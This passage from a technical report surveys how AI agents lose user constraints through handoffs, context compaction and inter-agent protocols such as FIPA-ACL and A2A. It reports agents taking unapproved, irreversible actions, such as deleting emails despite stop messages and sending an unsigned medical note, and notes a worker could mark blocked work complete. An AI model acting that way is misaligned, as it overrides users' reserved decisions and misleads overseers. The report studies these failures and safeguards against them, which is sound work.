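With the vague phrase, the three models leaked the fact in 73%, 50% and 38% of cases. Every more explicit wording kept leaks under 15%, at least when the researchers counted only recognisable words. With paraphrases included, the vague phrase failed in 65% to 92% of cases, and the worst result for a more explicit wording was 21%. (The bracketed numbers come from a separate model's judgement, which is why two of them are slightly lower.)

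A polite request worked almost as well as an order, so naming the act to avoid seems to matter more than a firm tone. "Use discretion" leaves the receiving agent to decide what to avoid, and an agent that then reveals the appointment has not clearly disobeyed, since it may not know what the sender was worried about.

Passing on the whole conversation did not prevent leaks. A single agent that read the original text, including its restrictions, leaked the fact in 20 of 48 cases with GPT-5-mini and 11 with DeepSeek. Agents that received a handoff message with an explicit restriction leaked it in two cases with GPT-5-mini and one with DeepSeek. A careful brief can therefore protect a secret better than the full history, probably because it states the restriction in a form the receiving agent can act on.

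Wang and colleagues also tested an allowlist, in which each fact carried a list of the audiences allowed to receive it. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 cases each, and Qwen3 leaked four times. When the researchers reversed the permissions, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 cases, about as often as with no restriction, and the other two models leaked in 38 and 35. Smaller errors caused fewer leaks. With 5% of the labels wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked twice and DeepSeek three times. With 30% wrong, they leaked 11 and 15 times.

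The researchers filled in the correct lists from their own answer key. A real sender would have to work out the permitted audiences from the conversation, and the summaries show how easily models lose that information. The list format added little here, since an explicit restriction in ordinary prose led to only zero, one and one leaks in the same test. Other experiments compare typed messages with free text more directly. Lists are useful in practice because ordinary software can read them and block a message to the wrong audience.

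A message can still reveal a secret after the forbidden phrases are deleted. After software removed those phrases, no output repeated them exactly, but two outside annotators agreed that 10 of 130 outputs still revealed something about the secret. One output no longer contained the words "lost their job" but warned the reader not to share the person's "employment status".

### Losses in ordinary summaries

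Agents also lose constraints outside tests. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox and to do nothing until told. The inbox's size triggered compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary to free up space in the context window. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post that Simon Willison reproduced on a blog. The agent carried on despite several messages telling it to stop.

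Compaction is close to a handoff because the agent then works from a summary, much as a worker works from a brief. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the inbox task 100 times with GPT-OSS-120B. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the only new message told it to continue, and in 30 sessions it deleted emails without approval. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 28 of those sessions. It had also dropped the instruction in 47 other sessions, in which the agent deleted no emails without approval.

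Stronger wording gave limited protection in the same study's wider tests. Introducing a rule as "an important constraint" raised its chance of surviving from 24% to 38% with one of the better summarising methods. Having a small model list the constraints in each of the user's messages and attach the list to the summary worked much better, preserving more than 90% of them.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule it could still see in full, but the models broke rules in 30% of runs after their context was compacted into a summary. For 81 of the compacted runs, a panel of judging models checked whether the summary still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 runs where the summary dropped it.

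Chen also had models act on one another's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summary and in 53% with one written by DeepSeek. With only 15 runs per combination, these figures are rough, but they suggest that a careful model cannot make up for a summary that omits the rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules and by six for general safety rules. A model may refuse to reveal someone's social security number whatever its summary contains, but it has no similar default of getting a firm's lawyers to approve a shortlist.

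### Checking actions against the original request

If rewriting weakens a constraint, a system can go back to what the user wrote. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparation but reserves some actions, such as making a payment or sending a record. The tools for the reserved actions were available throughout, and the tests involved no attacker or pressure on the agents.

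Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. Systems with an orchestrator and workers did so in 11.7% of tasks, and the rate was higher in systems with more layers. When a judging model found that the user's restriction had weakened or disappeared, this had happened at the first handoff in 88% of cases.

In one run, a doctor wanted a draft cardiology note to sign before it went back to the referring physician. The orchestrator's long brief asked for a note clearly marked for signature but left out the instruction to wait for the doctor to sign before sending it. A supervising agent between the orchestrator and the workers then passed on an empty message. Three workers each sent the note to the physician, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside record system.

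Weakened wording does not explain all of the unauthorised actions. In the deepest hierarchy, systems running on Qwen3.7 Plus took a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a weakened or missing restriction in only 1.3%. The judge may have missed some losses, or the workers may have ignored restrictions they had received. Empty messages like the one in the cardiology run also look more like a software fault, or a mistake in how agents used the software, than a wording problem.

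Xu and colleagues compared two safeguards. In the first, a separate model reads the user's original request and classifies each tool as allowed now, allowed after approval or not allowed. The system then checks every tool call against that policy, whatever the worker's brief contains. In the second, each agent passes the policy to the next agent in the chain and may make it stricter but never looser.

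Returning to the original request reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations. The largest drop, from 12.5% to 2.0%, came in systems where GPT-5.6 Sol led workers running on the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Across all configurations, task completion fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The travelling policy almost eliminated unauthorised actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 points. The agents could not predict what later workers would need, so they imposed too many restrictions. For example, an orchestrator at the vending-machine firm might limit a worker to searching for suppliers, which would stop it from opening the parts list.

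The first safeguard is probably more effective than its headline figures indicate. The test software approved every call that needed the user's confirmation, and most of the remaining unauthorised actions followed one of these automatic approvals. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had refused every time, unauthorised actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or less. With real users, the rate would be somewhere between the two results, depending on how carefully they read the requests.

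This check also depends on how clearly the user wrote the original request. In *MasDrift*, users state what has to wait. For example, a nurse must review a packet "before anything is sent". The vending-machine manager wrote only "once legal is happy", so the checking model would first have to interpret that phrase. If it classifies the email as needing approval, the system can hold the email and check with the manager.

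## What is lost over a chain of handoffs

A long job can pass through many agents, or through one agent whose software keeps replacing its history with a summary. Each message may then be based on the previous message rather than on the original events. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this as normal in deployed agents, where each new summary is written from the last one and can only lose more information. Agents in a chain may also have to pass on something that none of them has fully worked out yet.

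### Eight lives among dials and lamps

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules to measure how much of what an agent learns reaches its successors. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate the correct dial settings by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move in between. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. The agent wins after four completions. It is told none of this, not even the goal, and has to work out which of its actions made the lamps change or the game end.

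Each attempt, called a "life", earns up to five marks for progress. Each world has sixteen versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Successive lives use different versions, so a memorised series of moves is almost useless, while knowing a rule always helps. Each world's rules fit into 300 characters. With a designer's note of that length, the weakest model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, versus 0.6% without it.

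Liu then compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received a note of at most 300 characters, played, and wrote a new note based on the one it received and what happened in its own life. The table gives average marks. For the chain and the single agent, these are averages over lives five to eight.

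| Model | One life, no help | Chain of notes | Single agent | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |

The last column divides the chain's shortfall by what the single agent gained from experience. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this is

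(4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96) ≈ 26%

With four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life. The chains learned more slowly but were still improving at the end.

### Separating three causes

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. A new agent plays each life, it receives only a 300-character note, and the previous agent wrote that note without seeing the lives before its own. Liu ran two more chains to separate these effects. In the *record chain*, each new agent read every screen and action from all the earlier lives. In the *rewritten-note chain*, each new agent still received only 300 characters, but whoever wrote the note could first read the complete record.

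If M is the single agent's score, F the record chain's, C the rewritten-note chain's and R the ordinary chain's, then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The three terms on the right are the losses from changing the agent, from compressing once and from compressing repeatedly. Liu measured them for three models, each on the ten worlds where that model had lost the most.

| Model | Total loss (marks) | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
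|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing the agent did not clearly add to the loss. Writing each note from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for Sol, without making the notes longer. It recovered only 40% for Terra, probably because Terra was also worse at summarising a full record.

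The 82% slightly overstates the effect of repeated compression. Astra's fresh agents did better with the record than the agent that had experienced the events firsthand, which makes the total loss smaller and the recovered share larger. Repeated compression accounts for 60% of Astra's two compression losses combined. Choosing worlds with large losses also tends to select those where the chain was unlucky. Across all 56 worlds, Sol recovered 0.39 of 0.64 marks, or 61%. Repeated compression still causes most of the loss for the two strongest models, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest.

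### Why better instructions changed little

A rule can be missing from a note because the writer expressed it badly or never discovered it. Liu could check which had happened because each world's rules are a list of five to eight facts. Another model read only the note and answered a multiple-choice question about each fact, with "the note does not say" as one option.

Sol's notes gave 30% of the facts correctly after the first life and 50% after the fifth, and then stopped improving. Only about 6% of the facts in late notes were wrong, so most of the others were simply missing. A correct fact was still correct in the next note 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. If x is the share of correct facts, gains and losses roughly balance when

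0.11x = 0.14(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.56, close to the observed plateau. (Some of the apparent 11% loss may be grading error, because two grading models disagreed on 9% of judgements.)

The lamps illustrate why missing facts stay missing. An agent has to compare several dial settings to learn what a blinking lamp means, but it sees only a few in one life. When it sees a setting fail, it doesn't yet know that the detail matters, so it leaves the detail out of its note. Its successor sees a different setting fail and has nothing to compare it with. When the note-writers could read the full record, Sol's late notes contained 47% of the facts, compared with 24% in ordinary notes on the same worlds.

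Here no agent had the rule to pass on, whereas in the case of the missing "file_data" field, the orchestrator had the name and failed to pass it on. The chain also lost almost nothing, 0.03 marks, on the 13 worlds that Sol solved within two lives as a single agent. It lost 1.01 marks on the 23 worlds that Sol solved after the fourth life or never solved.

Asking for a better note did little. On Sol's ten worst worlds, the ordinary chain scored 1.65. An instruction to revise the inherited note raised the score to 1.98, while a structured ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57. Access to the record raised it to 3.47. Longer notes also helped. With a limit of 1,500 characters, the ordinary chain reached 3.83, perhaps because the writer had room for observations it could not yet explain. Doubling the limit to 3,000 brought no further gain.

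Several designers' notes contained every rule but failed the initial test until someone reworded them, so unclear phrasing may explain part of what a single compression loses. But it can't explain why the same models, writing under the same limit, did so much better once they could read the record.

People have done better at a similar task. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) had ten chains of eight people play unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game and left a message for the next player. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But this doesn't show that people write better handoffs, because their messages could grow, from a median of two sentences to six, and a player could pass on a route through a level, which would have been useless in Liu's changing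 versions.

### Summaries of facts that someone has already stated

Repeated compression can lose facts that the agent was told. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) summarised ten long programming conversations to about a sixth of their length, added new conversation, and repeated the process twice. They then asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, about details from the originals. It answered 90.1% of the questions correctly with the original conversation, 43.2% after one summary and 36.8% after three.

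Most of the loss here came from the first compression, whereas in Liu's worlds most of it came from repetition. A summary of a conversation has to discard most details before anyone knows which will matter, and the next summariser can copy those that remain. Liu's agents lost the chance to combine observations from different lives, which a single summary of the complete record largely preserves. Part of the first drop may also have occurred because the added conversation distracted the small model.

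Neither pattern quite fits the prediction in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) that errors grow faster and faster with each irreversible summary. Liu's results agree better with the paper's other prediction, that errors stay roughly flat when software keeps the originals and can look them up.

In one long run reported in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 audited 64 files while its software compacted the conversation into a summary more than a hundred times. Ten facts from the start of the job were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries. In a second run, the software stored those facts separately and restored all ten after every summary. But the software had not stored the audit plan. The agent skipped two phases and eventually invented a "Phase 52" in a sixteen-phase job, and the summaries kept repeating the mistake.

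When agents have to pass on everything they receive, a capable model loses very little. Zeng (*Faithful, Not Corrective*, 2026) sent work briefs containing twelve facts through six handoffs and told each agent to reissue the complete brief. DeepSeek V4 Flash preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model preserved 61% to 82%. Copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced someone's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains, the wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format.

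### Lost facts in bank checks

Agents can also fail to pass on facts they discovered themselves. In an August 2026 experiment, agents checked a bank's customers for signs of money laundering and had to refer some cases to a person. The same models did the work as a single agent, as a fixed pipeline of components, and as an orchestrator with workers. The experiment measured how often a relevant fact found by one component was weakened or missing when the component that had to act on it received the handoff.

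With a 32-billion-parameter model, when a fact had to cross two boundaries, this happened to none of the facts in the single agent, 56% in the pipeline and 85% under the orchestrator. With GPT-4.1 mini, the rate was 3% to 6%. These percentages are rough. The experiment had only about 100 episodes for each combination of model and design, 626 in total, and the percentages are based only on those in which a component had found the fact and it had to cross two boundaries.

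Losing a fact could make the deciding agent too lenient in some tasks and too cautious in others. Suppose one worker finds that a customer's name is on a sanctions list. If that fact is lost, the deciding agent approves an account that it should have referred. Now suppose the deciding agent knows about the match, and a worker finds from the date of birth that the listed person is someone else. If that fact is lost, the agent refers an innocent customer. Telling the agent to be more cautious would reduce the first error but increase the second. With weakened approvals in a single handoff, by contrast, more caution usually makes the action safer.

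### Taking over another agent's code

An agent that inherits half-finished work can sometimes rediscover what the message left out, but doing so takes extra work. KC and Budathoki (2026) call this extra work "handoff debt" in *Handoff Debt*. They created 181 handoffs by interrupting the model Qwen3.6-27B during 75 programming tasks, at up to three points in each: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Every successor received the task and the current files. Some also received the full log of earlier work, a prose summary, or a structured note with fields such as test results and remaining uncertainty.

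The table shows the median number of steps (model actions and tool results) that the successor needed, with the share of tasks solved in brackets.

| Successor | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 (46%) | 41 (52%) | 53 (51%) | 55 (51%) |
| Gemma | 49 (43%) | 21 (49%) | 33 (44%) | 39 (44%) |
| Devstral | 175 (34%) | 73 (49%) | 123 (44%) | 125 (45%) |

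Information about the earlier work cut the successor's steps by 20% to 59% and the text it had to process by 42% to 63%. These figures don't include the work of writing the notes. The effect on success was smaller, and for Qwen and Gemma the gains from notes could be due to chance. The success rates are higher than they would be for unfinished work alone, because in 61 of the 181 handoffs the code was already correct and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. On the 110 ordinary unfinished tasks, successors given only the files solved between 14% and 24%.

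When an agent took over after a failed test, it needed the most steps if it had only the files. The code contains the latest change but doesn't show which test failed or why the earlier agent responded as it did. A log or note can supply that information, but no format was always best. In one case, only the successor with the full log found a solution. In another, only the one with the structured note did, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the partial fix. In a third, the structured note left it unclear whether the code had passed its tests, and the successor that received it failed, while those with the log or the summary succeeded.

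A full log can also mislead its reader. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through programming tasks, using one pair of Claude models and one pair of GPT models. When the stronger model took over with the weaker one's full history, it recovered 47% (Claude) and 36% (GPT) of the quality gap between the two models. When it received only the edited files, it recovered 64% and 84%. The effect reversed when the weaker model took over. It kept 50% (Claude) and 79% (GPT) of the stronger model's advantage with the stronger model's history, but only 28% and 53% without that history.

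This seems to conflict with Liu's advice to give the next note-writer the complete record. A likely explanation is that the histories in Ganz and colleagues' experiment included the weaker model's reasoning, with its mistaken theories and dead ends, while Liu's record contained only screens and actions. Astra's fresh agents, which read that record without the old reasoning, did slightly better than the agent that kept its own reasoning. Nobody has compared the two kinds of record directly, but a developer who keeps a record for later agents could reasonably separate what happened from what the earlier agent thought about it.

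### Whether stronger models remove the loss

In the bank checks, a better model reduced the loss from as much as 85% to 6% or less. Zeng's stronger model lost almost nothing over six handoffs. But all six of Liu's models lost part of what they had learned, including GPT-6 Astra, which is far more capable than GPT-4.1 mini.

The tasks differ in what information the sender has when it writes. In the bank checks and the relayed briefs, some agent already had the fact, and the others only had to recognise that it mattered and repeat it, which a modest model can do reliably. In Liu's worlds, the agents had to infer the rule from evidence spread over several lives, and the chain separated that evidence before any agent could combine it.

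Greater ability also helps with inference, but it lets a model make progress on harder problems. Sol's chain lost 2.23 marks on worlds like the one with dials and lamps, its largest loss in any theme. The four weaker models lost only 0.2 to 0.7 there, because they learned little about those worlds even with their full history. Their largest losses were in other themes, including some where the two strongest models lost almost nothing. Liu concludes that a stronger model's losses shift to worlds it has only just become able to learn.

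The vending-machine firm could suffer both kinds of loss. If the manager writes that the hospital accepts deliveries only on weekdays, a strong model will probably keep this fact intact through any number of handoffs. But suppose a supplier is late only when an order combines two particular parts, and a different worker handles each order. Each worker might write "delivery late, cause unknown", and even a stronger model would need the order log to find the pattern, because it could not do so from the last note.

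## Message languages for agents, from KQML to A2A

Programs passed work to one another long before language models existed. They couldn't read prose, so their messages had to be exact, and from 1980 onwards researchers built a series of formal languages for writing them. Developers of language-model agents mostly did without these languages. In 2025 Google brought back part of the idea with Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents from different companies. The formal languages specify what kind of act a message performs, while A2A specifies which task it belongs to and that task's progress. Both leave much of what the user wants unspecified.

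### Announcements, bids and awards

In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith described the Contract Net protocol, which assigns work by a kind of auction. (A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange.) It has three main steps:

1. A program with a task broadcasts an *announcement* that summarises the task, states who may apply and what a bid must contain, and sets a closing time.
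2. Programs that are free and suitable send *bids* describing what they can offer.
3. The first program compares the bids and sends an *award* with the full task to the winner, which later reports back.

The winner can announce parts of its own task in the same way. Smith's main example was a network of sensors that mapped traffic. No single program had enough information to pick the best-placed sensors for each job, so it made sense to let the sensors bid.

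Bidding could also expose a misreading before any work starts. Suppose the vending-machine firm's orchestrator announces a search for "chip suppliers" and one bid offers access to food wholesalers' catalogues. That bid gives the orchestrator evidence that "chip" has two meanings. This works only if bids describe how the worker would do the job, since a bid of "available now, $2" would not reveal the misreading. Smith also assumed that the programs already shared a small language for describing tasks, so the auction determines who does the work but not what the task means.

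### Labelling each message with an act

In the early 1990s a US research programme produced KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which labels each message with the act it performs, such as "tell", "ask-one" or "achieve". The idea comes from speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated speaking as a kind of action. "Legal will approve the list by Friday" could be a prediction, a promise or an order, and a label removes that doubt. But KQML's designers at first explained the labels only informally, and different teams used them in different ways.

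The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body of companies and universities, tried to prevent this with formal logic. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defines 22 acts for its language, FIPA-ACL. They include a call for proposals, a proposal, an acceptance and a rejection, which together can run an auction like Smith's. Each act has feasibility preconditions (FP), which must hold before an agent performs it, and a rational effect (RE), which is the reason for performing it. The definition of a request from agent i to agent j to perform an action a is:

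⟨i, request(j, a)⟩

FP: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ Bᵢ Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬Bᵢ Iⱼ Done(a)

RE: Done(a)

B stands for belief and I for intention, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Symbols | In words | When an orchestrator asks a worker to find suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| FP(a)[i\j] | Any preconditions of the action that concern the sender's own beliefs or aims hold | Probably nothing to satisfy |
| Bᵢ Agent(j, a) | The sender believes that the receiver is the one who performs the action | The orchestrator believes that this search is the worker's to do |
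| ¬Bᵢ Iⱼ Done(a) | The sender does not believe that the receiver already intends to do it | The orchestrator does not think the worker is about to search anyway |
| Done(a) | The sender's aim is that the action takes place | The worker has found suppliers |

The first condition matters most when the requested action is itself a message. For example, an agent may ask whether the lawyers have approved the list only if it does not already have the answer.

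The sender hopes for a message's effect but cannot guarantee it. In FIPA's example, Harry wants to have a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. He can assume that Sally understands the question, but she may be too busy to answer.

FIPA's other acts include some distinctions that ordinary prose often blurs. "Cancel" tells the receiver that the sender no longer wants something done, but ordering the receiver to stop takes a separate request. An agent can "inform" another of a fact only if it believes the fact and does not think the other already has a view on it. If it thinks the other is unsure, the correct act is "confirm", and if it thinks the other believes the opposite, "disconfirm". To choose correctly, an orchestrator would have to consider what the worker knows, which the writer of a careless brief fails to do. But the rules only limit what an agent may send and don't require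 it to include any particular detail, such as the budget.

Even the definition of a request is not entirely settled. The annex that sets out the logic replaces the last precondition with Bᵢ ¬PGⱼ Done(a), where PG is a persistent goal, a weaker notion than intention. The sender must now believe that the receiver does *not* have the goal. An orchestrator that doesn't know what the worker plans to do satisfies the original precondition but not this one. FIPA states that the annex adds no new information, so programmers would have to choose between two incompatible rules.

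### Private beliefs and shared definitions

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected in 1998 that nobody can check conditions on an agent's beliefs from outside. If a worker informs an orchestrator that a supplier delivers within a week, the log records the message but not whether the worker believed it. Michael Wooldridge argued the same year that even an inspector with access to the program's code would need an agreed way to work out from the program's state what it believes, and for most programs there is none.

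FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved how to test whether an agent complies. Its flexible approach makes testing harder, because an agent's goals and intentions may exist only implicitly in the way someone wrote an ordinary program. An inspector would then struggle to show that any program lacked the right intention. Language models don't solve this, because a model's answer to a question about its beliefs is another message that would itself need checking.

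Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A worker that agrees to deliver a list by Friday is committed to doing so, and anyone with the log can check whether the list arrived. The court in *Embry* similarly held that the company president's private intention did not count. The objection is most serious for agents that work for different firms. A worker that serves the same user as its orchestrator has little reason to be insincere, so its false reports are more likely to be mistakes.

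The other main objection, which applies even to sincere agents, is that the label covers only the act. The content of a FIPA message is in a separate language, and the meaning of its terms comes from an *ontology*, a shared set of definitions. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent offers to sell 50 boxes of plums "for $5", and the formal version gives the quantity as 50 and the price of plums as 5. A buyer would owe $5 or $250, depending on how the ontology, called "fruit-market", defines "price".

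Every agent that FIPA certifies as compliant would need to support at least one act, "not-understood", which reports that the agent could not process a message. An agent could send it on meeting an unknown term, but a worker that takes "chips" to mean snacks would not send it, because that worker has no reason to think it has misunderstood.

Writing and agreeing on ontologies takes a lot of work, which language models let developers skip. According to an online guide from the engineering college VIPS, mainstream language-model agents do not use FIPA-ACL, although its vocabulary of acts recurs in newer protocols such as A2A. The resemblance to A2A is loose, because A2A does not label whether a message informs, asks or requests. Its fixed vocabulary describes the state of the task.

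### Cards, tasks and parts in A2A

A2A first appeared in April 2025, and two months later Google handed the project over to the Linux Foundation. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, dates the final text of version 1.0 to March 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the project moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP connects agents to tools and data, while A2A handles communication between independent agents.

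The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* assumes that neither agent can see the other's memory, tools or plans. A2A therefore builds in the isolation that designers of orchestrators choose for efficiency, and the message matters just as much. The specification calls the agent that asks for work the client and the agent that does it the server. This report still calls them the orchestrator and the worker, because it already uses "client" for the hospital or the university.

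An orchestrator finds a worker through the worker's *agent card*, a file at a standard web address. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference page for the protocol, lists the card's contents, including the agent's name, address, login method and skills. Software can use the agent's address directly, but a skill consists mostly of a name, a description and some keywords in ordinary language. These can be ambiguous, since a snack distributor and an electronics distributor could both list "chips".

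In A2A, an orchestrator can't direct a message to a particular skill, because even version 1.0 of the protocol still has no field for naming one. *A2A Protocol*, a documentation page from the software company Workato, explains that the worker agent selects a skill based on the message's content. If a supplier-search agent has separate skills for food and electronics, it may have to choose between them based on an ambiguous word such as "chips".

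Each piece of work is a *task* with its own identifier and one of nine states. A task can be submitted, in progress, or interrupted because the worker needs more information ("input required") or a login ("authorisation required"). It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no more messages. The ninth state is for tasks whose state is unknown. A separate context identifier groups related tasks, but it is only a label, and the worker's developer decides whether the worker uses it to look up earlier messages.

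Each message consists of *parts*, which can contain text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. Structured data can take any form, since A2A does not define fields such as "budget" or "deadline". In one of the specification's examples, an orchestrator asks for a list of "my open IT tickets" and attaches a schema (a fixed set of named fields) for the reply, with a ticket number and a description for each entry. The schema determines the layout of the list, but not whether a ticket that a technician has fixed but not yet closed counts as open.

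| Question | Where A2A puts the answer | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the work? | agent card | fixed address and login method, skills mostly in prose |
| Which job is this about? | task and context identifiers | fixed |
| What stage has it reached? | task state | one of nine values |
| What does the user want? | message parts | prose, a file or any structured data |

### A place to put a question

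With the "input required" state, a worker no longer has to end its task and send its question in place of a report. The state marks the message as a question and keeps the task open, and the orchestrator replies under the same identifier.

The specification's example starts with the request "Book me a flight". The worker sets the state to input required and asks where the user wants to fly from and to. The reply is "From San Francisco to New York". The example ends there, although the worker still doesn't know the date, the number of passengers or the price limit. The protocol would allow the worker either to ask again or to assume that the user wants one seat on the next flight.

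*Life of a Task*, part of A2A's documentation, recommends that the worker resolve ambiguities because it is the expert in its field, and tells it to ask when something is unclear. Relying on the worker's expertise is sensible for technical questions, such as which of two similar components fits a control board. It is less convincing for facts about the user, since an expert on microcontrollers has no special knowledge of the manager's budget. A2A gives the worker a way to ask but can't make it notice when it should, and agents in *AM-BENCH* rarely asked about missing constraints.

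The worker also decides when to mark a task as completed. Anyone can check that it did so, which makes this state closer to Singh's public commitments than to FIPA's private beliefs. But the state alone does not show that the work is correct. A worker that ran into a blocked web page could still mark its task as completed without mentioning the problem.

Two of the protocol's rules make it harder to pass on constraints. First, the specification warns that messages are not reliable for delivering critical information, partly because an orchestrator that loses its connection may miss some status updates. Results belong in a separate object, the *artifact*. A worker that has found suppliers but is still waiting for the lawyers should therefore say so in the artifact as well as in a message.

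The other rule concerns *extensions*, which let developers add their own fields, such as a spending limit. If an orchestrator requests a version of an extension that the worker does not support, the worker should normally ignore the extension and continue. It must return an error only if its own card marks the extension as required. This keeps the work moving when the extension formats citations, but when it sets a spending limit, the purchase can go ahead without the limit, which is the reverse of a penalty default. An orchestrator should check the card before relying on such a field.

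### The vending-machine request in both languages

To express the manager's request in FIPA-ACL, the orchestrator first has to decide what kind of act each part is. The search is an ordinary request. The email fits "request-when", a request to act once some condition becomes true.

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name orchestrator)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name worker))
  :content
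    "((action (agent-identifier :name worker)
       (find-suppliers chip (max-cost budget))))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology vending-firm)

(request-when
  :sender (agent-identifier :name orchestrator)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name worker))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name worker)
       (email shortlist (iota ?x (client ?x))))
      (approved legal shortlist))"
  :language fipa-sl
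  :ontology vending-firm)
```

The A2A version can simply contain the manager's sentence. A complete message would also have a field marking it as from the orchestrator.

```
{
  "messageId": "msg-1",
  "parts": [
    {"text": "Find suppliers for the chips we need, keep it
      under budget, and send the shortlist to the client
      once legal is happy."}
  ]
}
```

| Wording | Defect in the FIPA messages | Defect in the A2A message |
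|---|---|---|
| "the chips we need" | gone if the ontology gives "chip" one meaning | remains |
| "the client" | remains, but software may detect it | remains |
| "the shortlist" | remains unless the ontology sets a size | remains |
| "under budget" | remains unless the ontology requires a number | remains |
| "once legal is happy" | partly gone, since the email has to wait | remains |

The FIPA version does best on the lawyers' approval. "Request-when" makes the approval a condition, so a worker can't treat it as a remark about timing. But the condition is only that the worker believes the lawyers have approved, so a worker that reads "legal has the shortlist" as approval would meet it. The message also doesn't specify what counts as approval or what to do if it never comes.

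The formal wording for "the client" is also useful because FIPA makes the sender choose among "iota", which means "the one thing that fits this description", "any" and "all". If the sender chooses "iota" and the worker's records list both the hospital and the university as clients, software can detect that there is no single match and return an error. If the records list only the university, the worker will email the university.

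An ontology that separates "microcontroller" from "potato-chip" would force the orchestrator to choose one. This helps an orchestrator that knows what the manager meant but writes carelessly. But an orchestrator that has misunderstood the manager will choose the wrong term, and the worker will see no ambiguity to ask about. Similarly, an orchestrator that has to enter a budget it doesn't know may guess.

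The five defects in the A2A message come from its wording, not its format. The orchestrator could fix them by using the precise wording suggested earlier for each phrase. It could also put the values in a structured part if both agents had agreed on the fields beforehand, though only experiments can show whether such fields work better than careful prose.

### Whether agents should use human language at all

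Some researchers think the trouble lies in human language itself. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, start from the way language models represent information internally, as long lists of numbers. To write a message, a model has to turn this internal state into words. They describe the step as a function

f : H → L

where H is the set of possible internal states and L the set of possible texts. Many states lead to the same text, so the receiver can't work backwards to the exact state that produced it. If the sender's state is h and the receiver's reconstruction is ĥ, the two almost always differ. Zhou and colleagues then add up the expected squared difference over all steps of a conversation,

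Σ E[‖h − ĥ‖²]

and conclude that misunderstandings build up. They also argue that training a model to predict the next word does not prepare it to keep to a role or track who depends on whom, and they call for models trained from the start to work with other agents.

The first part of the argument is true but proves less than it seems to. A worker doesn't need the orchestrator's exact internal state, only enough information to choose the right action, which is what Heng's condition for incomplete briefs tests. If two internal states would both lead the worker to order the small lot, sending the same text for both does no harm. The sum is not strong evidence of growing misunderstanding either. Its terms are never negative, so it can't fall even if the agents understand each other better with every message. In Zeng's relays, a capable model lost very few facts.

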